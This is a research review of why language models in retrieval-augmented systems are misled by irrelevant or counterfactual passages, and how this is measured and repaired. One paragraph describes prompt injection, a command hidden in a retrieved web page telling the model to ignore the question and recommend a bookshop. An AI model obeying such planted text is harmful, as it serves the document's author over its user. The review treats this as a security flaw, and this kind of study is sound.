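# Over-reliance on retrieved context in language models: causes, measurement and remedies

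## How retrieved passages reach a language model and what over-reliance means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, a company's manuals or the open web, and gives the passages it finds to a language model along with the user's question. Developers use RAG because a model's training data ends at some date and leaves out private documents, and because users can check an answer against the retrieved passages.

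A person using a search engine can skip a useless result, but a language model receives it as part of the text from which it computes its answer. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* that irrelevant text has therefore gone from a nuisance to a direct cause of wrong answers. Over-reliance on retrieved context means that a model's answer changes in response to passages that contain no evidence for that answer.

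### From documents to an answer

Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, divide the basic process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software converts the documents to plain text and cuts it into passages short enough for a model's limited input. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named the method, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

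The retriever, which searches the documents, converts each incoming question into a vector too and scores passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. BM25, an older method that is still common, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Both methods measure resemblance, so a passage can score highly without answering the question.

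The retriever returns a ranked list of passages, and the system forwards the k highest-ranked, called the top-k. In the simplest systems k is fixed, so a system with k set to five forwards five passages even when no document in the collection contains the answer. Recall is the share of relevant passages that the retriever returns, and precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant. Recall computed separately for each question and then averaged is called macro-recall. Raising k tends to improve recall but lower precision.

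In the last step, a program combines the question, the top-k passages and an instruction into one prompt, and the reader responds to it. In this report, "the reader" always means the language model that writes the answer. Gao and colleagues note that the instruction can either confine the reader to the passages or let it use what it learned in training. This choice matters a great deal for the experiments below. Some systems repeat the whole cycle many times within one task, and Dai and colleagues warn that a single misleading passage can then affect all the later steps.

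### One question, four passages

For example, a model might be asked, "In what year was Abraham Lincoln born?" The correct answer is 1809. A retriever, or an experimenter standing in for one, might supply any of the following passages.

| Kind of passage | Example | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky on February 12, 1809." | Contains the information needed for the correct answer |
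| Hard distractor | "Robert Lincoln, Abraham Lincoln's eldest son, was born in 1843." | On the topic of the question, without the answer |
| Counterfactual passage | "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky in 1819." | Gives a wrong answer to the question |
| Random passage | "Coral reefs grow best in warm, shallow water." | No connection to the question |

The example works because nearly any current model gives 1809 without any passages. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its training alone. The term refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which hold this knowledge. If a model answers 1809 unaided and 1843 after reading about Robert, the passage caused the error. The same test is much less informative for an obscure person, because the model may not know the correct answer unaided. Mallen, Asai and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language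 Models* (2022), found that GPT-3 davinci-003, one of the largest models of the time, correctly answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects in their collection. People also need retrieval most for these questions.

Not all researchers classify passages the same way. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, sort them by similarity to the question and support for the answer. For a question about who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, their distracting passage mentions the festival and the year but not Jimi Hendrix. Their "distracting" class also includes passages that contradict the correct answer, so Robert's 1843 and the false 1819 would both belong to it.

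The word "irrelevant" is even less precise. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, point out that "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia" and a remark about the footballer Messi would all count as irrelevant to the question of which continent Greece is on, though one would expect them to have very different effects. Some irrelevant text even helps. When a Llama model had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, it favoured "love" and "football", but it ranked "Spanish" first once the experimenters added a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia. The term "hard distractor" therefore describes what a passage contains, and researchers still have to measure whether the passage distracts a model.

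Hard distractors are the passages without an answer that a working system is most likely to retrieve, because a retriever selects for resemblance to the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, in *The Distracting Effect* (2025), confirmed an earlier finding that irrelevant passages from a strong retriever are more distracting than those from a weak one. A stronger retriever returns fewer irrelevant passages, but those it does return resemble the question more closely. Random passages are mainly useful as an experimental control.

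### What counts as over-reliance

A reader over-relies on its context when a passage that holds no evidence for the correct answer nevertheless changes the answer. This is a claim about the difference between two runs, with the same question, the same instruction and the same other passages, one run with the passage in question and one without. If Acc(S) is the share of questions that the reader gets right when given the set of passages S, then the harm done by adding a passage d is

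Acc(S) − Acc(S ∪ {d}).

A positive value indicates distraction, meaning that adding d, a passage without evidence, made the answer worse. If S is empty, the value compares the reader's answer given d with its answer from parametric knowledge alone. If S contains a gold passage, the value measures whether d worsens an answer for which the reader already has the evidence.

Yeh and Li tested Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, on 150 trivia questions that it could answer unaided. It got 90.4% right when given a single relevant passage, 8.5% when given a single distracting passage, and 1.7% when given a single random one. Most of the loss came from refusals to answer, which made up 61.8% of responses with the distracting passage and 97.6% with the random one. Wrong answers made up 29.7% and 0.7%, respectively. When one relevant passage was mixed with three distracting ones, accuracy was 82.6%,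 and with three random ones it was 87.7%, so the relevant passage prevented most of the loss but not all of it.

A model can therefore over-rely on retrieved passages without using them all equally, and it can over-rely on a passage without citing it or giving a definite answer based on it. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) planted false values in retrieved passages and found that 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value also declined to give a definite answer. A passage can also shift an answer that never mentions it.

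The instruction in the prompt complicates all of these measurements. Fasolino's reader, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages, but refused every question when it received three true but off-topic ones. However, the developer had instructed it to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information", so it was right to refuse. (The run without passages necessarily used a different instruction, and the study had only 37 distinct questions, so the size of the gap is a rough estimate.) Yeh and Li print the prompts they used to grade answers and sort passages but not the one that asked for the answer, so it is unclear how much of Gemma's refusing comes from a similar instruction. Some of it comes from training, since the base version of the model, before the instruction tuning that trains a model to follow requests,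 still got 79.5% right with a distracting passage and 89.4% with a random one.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied whether models were told to put the documents first even if they seemed mistaken, or allowed to override them with their own knowledge. They took passages that supported the correct answer, edited one assertion to support a false answer of the same type, and counted how often a model adopted the falsehood on questions it had answered correctly without documents. On a set of trivia questions, seven models accessed through providers' interfaces, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, adopted it on average in 20 to 25% of cases when told to put the documents first, depending on where in the passage the answer stood. The rate was 8 to 13% when they were allowed to override the documents. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters adopted the falsehood more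 often, at 34 to 43% under the first instruction and 22 to 28% under the second.

The higher rate largely reflects the model following instructions. The lower rate is closer to true over-reliance, since the model was allowed to disagree with the passage and often did not. Even so, a counterfactual passage does offer evidence, though false, and a model with a shaky grasp of a fact would usually do well to defer to a reference work. This reason for deferring does not apply when a model answers 1843 because a passage gave the birth year of Lincoln's son. It therefore seems unwise to combine results from counterfactual passages and hard distractors into a single "robustness" score.

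Models also fairly often make the opposite error of ignoring good evidence, such as answering with something else when the gold passage gives 1809. Yeh and Li gave Gemma3-27B relevant passages for 50 trivia questions it could not answer unaided, and found that 65.2% of its answers were correct and 27.8% were still wrong. They suggest that the passage often fails to shift the model's internal state enough, though some of those errors could also be misreading. Reducing one fault can worsen the other, and a test made up only of misleading passages would not show this, because a model that discounted all context would look perfectly robust. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a benchmark with an added condition in which the context is correct, so models lose points if they discount all context.

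Prompt injection is also a different problem. Someone hides a command in a document, such as a line in a web page about Lincoln telling the model to disregard the question and recommend a bookshop. Dai and colleagues treat this as a known security vulnerability of systems that read untrusted text. The model fails by obeying the document as though it were the user. The passage about Robert Lincoln, by contrast, is entirely true, contains no command, and was not written to mislead.

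### How the problem came to light

Current models have long since overtaken the systems in this part. These systems still matter because the first reader models were trained in a way that most of their successors were not.

Lewis and colleagues trained the reader jointly with the part of the retriever that encodes questions. In one version of their system the reader considered each passage separately, and the system then added up the results, weighted by the retriever's confidence:

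p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where x is the question, y the answer, and the sum runs over the top-k passages z. Suppose the retriever gives the gold passage about Lincoln a weight of 0.8 and the passage about Robert 0.2, and suppose the reader assigns 1809 a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.3 after the second. The total for 1809 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A distractor could pull on the answer only in proportion to its weight, and training could adjust the weights to favour passages that led to correct answers. In this version, accuracy kept rising as the system retrieved more passages. In a second version, which could draw on a different passage for each word, it peaked at ten.

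In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) trained the reader separately from the retriever, on up to 100 retrieved passages per question. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved accuracy by 6% on the TriviaQA question set and by 3.5% on Natural Questions. Training on many passages seems to have been essential. When given 100 passages per question from Natural Questions, a reader trained on only five scored 37.8%, while one trained on 100 scored 46.5%. At this stage, more passages generally meant better answers, and there was little reason to worry about useless ones.

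Later systems dropped the special training. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, placed a retrieved document in front of the input of an unmodified general model. This improved text prediction about as much as making the model two to three times larger, and it worked even with models that developers could reach only through a company's interface. But these models had not been trained to handle a retriever's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues, who used unmodified models in the same way, found that retrieval helped overall but could hurt large models on questions about popular subjects, where the models could often answer without it and the retrieved text could mislead them. Dai and colleagues have since found that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model from that period, answered 23.6% of questions correctly with no passages and 8.0% with only passages that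 lacked the answer.

An experiment without a retriever made distraction widely known. Researchers had shown as early as 2017 that added sentences could mislead question-answering systems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on large language models using school mathematics. They chose 100 problems that the models of the day could mostly solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each, in many variants. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age now. The added sentence was about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer of 24.

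With a prompt that showed the model how to reason step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its performance was erratic, and for only 6% of the original problems did it answer correctly with every variant of the added sentence tested. Added sentences on the topic of the problem lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones (63.1% correct against 80.7%), which fits the later finding about hard distractors. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

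The experiment showed that irrelevant text can make a capable model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly, although it used mathematics problems rather than search results, and the model could not have recalled the answers from training as it could Lincoln's birth year. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated it with problems generated so that they could control the irrelevant material exactly. They found that this material still led newer models to choose worse steps and make more arithmetic errors. Neither study set out to find the mechanism inside the model, but Niu and colleagues have proposed a partial one called contextual entrainment, in which a word becomes more probable merely because it appeared earlier in the input.

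## Why irrelevant passages change the answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token of its answer, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers have found that an irrelevant passage can raise the logit of a wrong token and can also lower the logit of the right one.

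### How attention divides among passages

Nearly all current readers are transformers, which process the input through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads gather information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments below, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. The last position in the prompt is called the answer position because the model predicts the next token from the numbers it has computed there.

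A head at the answer position assigns each token j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i),

where the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The head then adds up the information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights. Exponentials are always positive, so no token gets a weight of exactly zero. The weights also sum to one, so a new passage has to take its share from something else.

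In the invented example below, the question is again when Lincoln was born, and the retriever supplies three passages: the gold passage, the one about his son Robert, and the one about coral reefs. To keep the arithmetic short, the example treats the question and each passage as single tokens. The "push" is how strongly a source would favour 1809 over 1843 if it had all the weight.

| Source | Score | Push | Weight with gold passage only | Weight with gold and coral | Weight with all three |
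|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2 | +1 | 27% | 26% | 21% |
| Gold passage | 3 | +5 | 73% | 71% | 56% |
| Robert's birth year | 2 | −5 | – | – | 21% |
| Coral reefs | 0 | 0 | – | 4% | 3% |
| Lead of 1809 over 1843 | | | 3.92 | 3.79 | 1.98 |

The coral passage doesn't directly make either answer more likely, but it slightly lowers the lead over 1843 by taking weight from the useful sources. The passage about Robert takes more weight and also makes 1843 more likely, so the lead falls by half. With ten passages like the one about Robert and no coral passage, the gold passage would keep only 20% of the weight and 1843 would win.

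Softmax alone does not make distraction inevitable. If the head had learned to score the coral passage at −10, the passage would get a weight of about two in a million. The experiments below examine why trained models give useless text enough weight to matter, and how that text affects the answer.

### Words in the prompt become more likely

Niu and colleagues measured how much an added text raises the probability of its own words. They had GPT-2 XL and four Llama models complete short factual prompts such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and put one of four kinds of text in front:

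- a related sentence, "On the inside, bananas are white";
- an irrelevant sentence, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa";
- a single random word, such as "Promotion";
- a counterfactual sentence, "On the inside, bananas are green".

The related sentence resembles a hard distractor, and the sentence about Ottawa resembles a random passage. The counterfactual sentence contains a false claim about bananas and nothing about mangoes, so it does not give a wrong answer to the question, as a counterfactual passage would.

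The added text made its key word more probable in every model. These words normally had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added text could raise them by a factor of 10 to 100. Even a random word had this effect, so meaning cannot be the whole explanation. Meaning still mattered, because the rise was larger for false sentences than for true ones. The right word's score also fell slightly when the text was irrelevant or random, except in the one instruction-tuned Llama model.

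A hundredfold rise from a probability of 0.00001 is only 0.001, so entrainment alone will rarely overturn a high-confidence answer. It should do more harm when confidence is low, or when the wrong word was already plausible, such as another nineteenth-century year for Lincoln's birth.

Entrainment resembles induction, an older finding that a model that has seen token A followed by token B tends to predict B when A appears again. For example, after the nonsense sequence "Category 40 ids node struction", a later "Category 40 ids node" makes "struction" the most likely next token. Unlike induction, entrainment does not need this repeated cue, but a hard distractor often provides it anyway because it shares phrases such as "was born in" with the question.

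Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, tested how much copying remains without the cue. They replaced the earlier A with a different token and changed nothing else. The heads they had selected for copying kept 7 to 26% of their effect on B, depending on the model, while heads selected for induction kept at most 4%. Copying therefore does occur without a cue, but in these heads it is much weaker than with one.

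To find the heads behind entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on/off switch, then used gradient descent to search for a small set whose removal most favoured the right word over the distracting one. They searched separately for each of 15 relations, such as country and capital, and found sets of 30 to 110 heads, about 3 to 10% of the total.

The set for capitals had 36 heads. On test questions about capitals, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th among the model's predictions without the added text and 38th with it. With the 36 heads switched off, it ranked 1,290th even with the added text, so these heads produce most of the rise. Switching them off lowered performance on spelling correction and translation by at most about 3%. The right capital ranked first in every condition, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the rise causes a wrong answer.

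### Does each relation have its own heads?

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to each relation, because their searches returned a different set of heads for each one. If so, switching them off would be impractical in RAG, where a single prompt can mix dates, places, prices and job titles. Two later studies found that the sets had more in common.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured entrainment as how much a sentence in the prompt raises the average per-token log-probability of that same sentence as a reply. They searched for heads separately for 16 relations in six models and kept only those selected in at least half of the searches, which made up 2 to 4% of all heads. Switching off these shared heads cut entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off each relation's own set cut it to 0.05.

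Switching off the shared heads improved accuracy more, though. A true but unhelpful sentence had lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Accuracy rose to 64.5% with the shared heads switched off, but only to 62.1% with the relation-specific sets switched off. On questions with no added sentence, removing the relation-specific sets lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads. The more thorough removal seems to remove something useful as well. Even the better result recovers less than a quarter of the loss, so entrainment heads can explain only part of the distraction in this test.

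Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested the claim more directly by switching off heads found on one relation and measuring the effect on others. Their prompts put a true fact before a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They grouped 19 relations into four families and selected 80 heads in each search. They measured recovery, the share of the right answer's lost lead that returns when the heads are switched off. A recovery of 1 means the lead is back to its original size, and a higher value means it is larger than before.

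Heads from the same relation worked best, followed by heads from a related relation and then heads from an unrelated one. But a set of 80 heads found by searching all the relations together had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than the average of 1.40 for the relations' own sets. It shared about 33 heads with the average relation-specific set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. With only 20 heads, the relation's own set did better, with a recovery of 0.30 against 0.21.

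This evidence favours a common core of heads, with additional heads for particular relations. Searches for a small set of heads can return different results even if there is a common core, because many heads have overlapping functions. However, Zheng and Shi's prompts repeat the phrasing of the question, which triggers induction, so part of their common core may be heads that continue patterns in general.

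### Why the right answer loses support

Entrainment explains how a wrong word's score rises, but not why the right word's score falls. Kukreja and colleagues traced this fall in five open base models with at most 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL.

In one paper's main example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the 2.6 drop caused by a false statement that the capital is Munich. A drop of 2.3 makes "Berlin" about a tenth as likely as before, relative to any word whose logit stays the same. A sentence about Paris being the capital of France raised the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8, presumably because it showed what kind of answer to give.

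The researchers first looked at the feed-forward networks, the other main component of each layer. These networks work on one position at a time and add associations learned in training. At "Germany" they add information about Germany, and at "Computers" they add words connected with computers. The sentence about computers barely changed what they added at "Germany", so the model's information about the country had not been lost.

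Some attention heads then copy words to the answer position. When the researchers replaced the information at a copied word's position with another word's but kept the attention weights fixed, the heads' output shifted towards the new word. These heads can also copy a mixture of several words at once.

Heads in the middle layers attend to the kind of information the question requires. They gave about 1% of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19 to 27% for a correct answer stated in the prompt. If these were the only heads that affected the answer, irrelevant text would do little harm.

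The researchers found the loss of support in another group of heads, mostly in the late layers, which they named intrusion heads. They scored each head by how much attention it gave the irrelevant text and how much its support for the right answer fell. They then split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. The irrelevant text promoted words like "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin", which lost support because the contributions from the question and the answer position weakened. In GPT-2 XL, where the fall was largest, the heads' support for the right answer dropped by 2.95, and only 0.04 of this came directly from the irrelevant text.

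This resembles the dilution in the worked example, but lost attention does not fully explain it. In Llama-3.1-8B, 9 percentage points of these heads' attention went to the irrelevant text, and about 8 of those points came from the marker that opens every input rather than from the question. When the researchers compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared, but the promotion of irrelevant words remained. Some of the harm therefore seems to come from having any text before the question. Both the attention to irrelevant text and the fall in the right answer's score levelled off at about 50 tokens, so a long irrelevant passage may not lower that score much more than a short one.

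The copied words seem to contribute little to the loss, although the word "pathway" suggests that each step causes the next. When the researchers removed the copying heads' influence on what the intrusion heads looked for, the predictions hardly changed, so the intrusion heads appear to draw on the irrelevant text directly.

The intrusion heads also seem to differ from the entrainment heads. None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B was among the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. The overlap expected by chance is only 0.7 heads, so this alone is weak evidence. However, 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

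### Two ways to repair the damage

Kukreja and colleagues tried two repairs in four of the models, leaving out GPT-2 XL. They used two sets of school mathematics problems with irrelevant information added, questions that need two Wikipedia passages to answer (HotpotQA), and medical questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA).

The oracle repair runs the model again without the irrelevant text and copies its state at the answer position into the run that includes it, for every token of the answer. On average, this recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. A working system could not do this, because it would have to know which text was irrelevant. The figure is also less surprising than it looks, because the state is copied near the end of the network (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), after the clean run has completed most of its computation.

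The more practical repair was a mask that kept about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of all heads, from attending to the context at the answer position. It recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy, ranging from 48.5% on HotpotQA to 63.3% on PubMedQA. On one of the mathematics sets, irrelevant sentences had lowered Llama's accuracy from 64% to 47%, and the mask raised it to 59%. Part of the benefit comes from softmax, which redistributes the blocked attention to the remaining tokens. If a head gave a quarter of its attention to the context, blocking that attention multiplies the weight on each remaining token by 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33.

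The researchers chose the heads once, using simple factual prompts. When they repeated the search on the other tasks, they found at least nine of the same ten heads each time. Masking 20 heads, including some that also help the model use good evidence, recovered only 30.5%.

The mask does not distinguish gold passages from irrelevant ones. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and one that stated the answer, masking all of the context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. RAG prompts normally contain this mix of relevant and irrelevant text. The HotpotQA and PubMedQA prompts also included the supporting passages, but masking helped overall on those datasets, so its net effect probably depends on the task. Masking also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface do not usually provide.

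### When a model can tell passages apart

Yeh and Li recorded the model's whole hidden state at the answer position in each layer and compared prompts with relevant, distracting, random and no passages. In Llama4-17B, the states for random passages had separated from the rest by layer 23. Those for relevant and distracting passages stayed mixed until around layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. This fits the finding that hard distractors mislead models more than random passages do, since the model has fewer layers left in which to discount the distractors.

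In the last layers, the states for prompts with relevant passages moved back towards those for prompts with no passages. Yeh and Li infer that parametric knowledge regains influence in these layers, which would help explain why models sometimes ignore good evidence on questions they cannot answer without it. They also found that adding three distracting or random passages to a relevant one hardly changed the final state. These comparisons reduce thousands of numbers to two dimensions, so they show where states differ but not why.

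### Whether larger models are less distractible

Larger models are better at resisting some kinds of text and worse at resisting others. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and found that it follows a power law, E(N) = a·N^b, where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means that entrainment falls as models grow. The last column below is calculated from the paper's values of b.

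| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Example | b | Change in entrainment for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | −53% |
| Related | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.135 | −27% |
| Irrelevant | "The water is warm." | +0.091 | +23% |
| Random | "Calculator." | +0.217 | +65% |

The Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, showed the same split. The researchers suggest that larger models get better both at copying from context and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word contains no claim to filter out. The researchers did not examine the models' internals to check this explanation.

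A random word's boost to its own logit grew from 0.82 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 1.97 in the largest, while the boost from related text fell from 7.06 to 3.90. Even in the largest model, related text had about twice the effect of a random word. This comparison is the more important one for RAG, because retrievers return related text far more often than random words.

In Liu and Chu's tests of 20 models from four newer families, sentence-level entrainment fell with size, for example from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Distraction rose with size, but they use that term for any change in the probability of a reply that is not in the prompt, including a rise for a suitable reply. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an opinion in the prompt added 0.06 to the probability of an opinion that answered the question, compared with 0.27 in the largest. Larger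 models therefore seem to repeat the prompt less and respond more to its topic and style, which can help or hurt.

The two studies agree that entrainment from true, related sentences falls with model size. Liu and Chu did not test random words, so their results do not contradict the rise found for those. The studies disagree about false statements, for which sentence-level entrainment rose slightly with size. The newer models might explain this, or the different measure might, since the rest of a sentence is easy to copy once a reply has begun to repeat it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models went along less often with beliefs in the prompt that contradicted their own. None of these scaling results measures how many more questions a larger model answers correctly when given hard distractor passages.

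### Does training cause over-reliance?

One common-sense explanation is that a model doesn't learn to ignore supplied text if that text is nearly always relevant in its training examples. Prompt instructions to answer from the passages would then reinforce the habit of using whatever text is supplied. Zhou and colleagues' results support the claim about prompts, but the evidence about training is more mixed.

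Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) provide the most direct support in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were from the question's own field. Models trained with more documents from the right field were better at using supporting documents in the test, but they did worse with no documents and were misled more often by documents that supported a wrong answer. Since the number of training documents was always the same, the difference came from their relevance.

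The researchers then trained only part of each model on the relevant documents. Models with only the attention heads trained used supporting documents better but were easier to mislead. Models with training limited to the feed-forward networks, which researchers associate with stored knowledge, did better without documents. So training on relevant documents seems to teach a model to look in its context for answers it might otherwise have memorised.

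They also give a theoretical reason why this can happen. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that a model's parameters must hold to keep its error at or below ρ, given a context of length k. For any longer context m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ),

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra text and do what the other model did. The result shows that a longer context allows a model to store less, though not that training will actually lead it to do so. In their experiments with small artificial tasks, models came to depend on the examples in the prompt for some tasks, such as flipping bits, but not for arithmetic modulo 10. The researchers think this happens when using the examples is easier to learn than the rule itself.

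These experiments tested documents that support a wrong answer, and it is unclear whether hard distractors that contain no answer would have the same effect. They also used fine-tuning designed for the purpose, whereas ordinary instruction tuning, which developers apply to almost every reader, often has the opposite effect. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models in *Rewired or Gated?*. They gave each model a false claim, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, either as one blunt sentence or as a short, detailed passage. The table shows how often the models followed the claim.

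| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models rely much less on a bare sentence but hardly changed their response to a detailed passage, which is closer to what a retriever returns. Mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, so tuning seems to have changed how strongly they act without building a new mechanism.

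Other comparisons mostly gave similar results. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* found that base models were generally at least as susceptible to contradictory context as their tuned versions, although the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed with the context 18.1% more than its base version. In Liu and Chu's tests, the base Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% when a true but unhelpful sentence came first, while the tuned version's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%.

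Yeh and Li found that tuned models refuse to answer questions they would otherwise get right when they see useless passages. With a distracting passage, the base version of Gemma3-27B declined to answer in only 4.7% of cases, far less often than the tuned version. Random passages shifted the tuned model's internal state a great deal and the base model's very little. Tuning can therefore make a model less likely to repeat what a passage says but more likely to refuse because of it, so this finding need not conflict with the previous point.

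The premise that tuning examples nearly always depend on the supplied text is also doubtful. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) starts from the opposite view, that some instruction-tuning examples rely less on the user's context and so teach models to pay less attention to it. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) likewise cites earlier work in which training on questions a model could already answer made it rely more on parametric knowledge. These results are compatible with Uzunoglu and colleagues' if training on examples the model can solve only with the passages teaches it to depend on them, while training on examples it can solve anyway teaches it to disregard them.

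That is an inference from separate experiments, and nobody has tested it on the training data of the commercial models that many RAG systems use. Training on retrieved passages cannot be the original cause of entrainment, because GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019, shows it too. Ordinary text is a more likely origin. A word that has appeared once in a text often appears again, so expecting repetition helps a model predict text. None of these studies tested this explanation either.

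## Measuring what the retriever finds and misses

Because irrelevant passages can change an answer, a test of a retriever has to count the irrelevant passages the retriever returns as well as the relevant ones it misses. For each test question, developers need a list of the relevant passages in the collection, compiled by human annotators or a language model. They don't need to run the reader, so the test takes little compute and separates search failures from reading failures.

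### Recall, precision and hit rate

Let G be the set of relevant passages for a question and T the set of k passages that the retriever returns. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about text and images, uses the standard definitions:

Recall@k = |T ∩ G| / |G|

Precision@k = |T ∩ G| / k

Hit@k = 1 if |T ∩ G| > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where |T ∩ G| is the number of relevant passages among the top k. The hit rate is the average of Hit@k over all questions. If a question has two relevant passages and the retriever returns five passages that include one of them, recall is 0.5, precision is 0.2 and the question counts as a hit.

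*Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a report on adapting Nvidia's Nemotron models to Greek, describes the retriever's recall as a cap on every later score, because the reader model cannot use a passage that never enters the prompt. The cap is strict only when the model cannot answer from parametric knowledge.

### Two ways to average recall

Suppose a retriever returns 20 passages for each of four questions, with these results:

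| Question | Relevant passages in the collection | Relevant passages returned | Recall | Irrelevant passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 0.9 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 19 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 19 | | 61 |

Micro-recall pools the passages from all the questions, which gives 19/25 = 0.76. Macro-recall averages the four recall values, which gives (0.9 + 0 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.35.

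Question A has 20 of the 25 relevant passages, so it accounts for 80% of the weight in micro-recall. The retriever finds no evidence for questions B and D, but this hardly affects the score. When micro-recall is well above macro-recall, the retriever is doing worse on questions with few relevant passages, which are often about the obscure subjects for which people most need retrieval.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found a similar gap in precision when they asked Llama-3.1-8B to highlight the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles. With one set of examples in the prompt, precision was 0.47 averaged over all query-article pairs, but 0.37 averaged by query. They attribute the difference to queries with few relevant articles. They used the higher, pooled figures for the rest of their analysis, which makes the low precision on those queries harder to see.

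Macro-recall can also be higher than micro-recall. *TaxoBench* (2026) scored AI research agents on how many of the papers in expert-made surveys they found. The best agent had a micro-recall of 20.92% and a macro-recall of 22.14%, so it did slightly better on surveys with fewer papers. The benchmark's main results combine micro-averaged recall with macro-averaged precision, so anyone comparing published figures needs to check which average each one uses.

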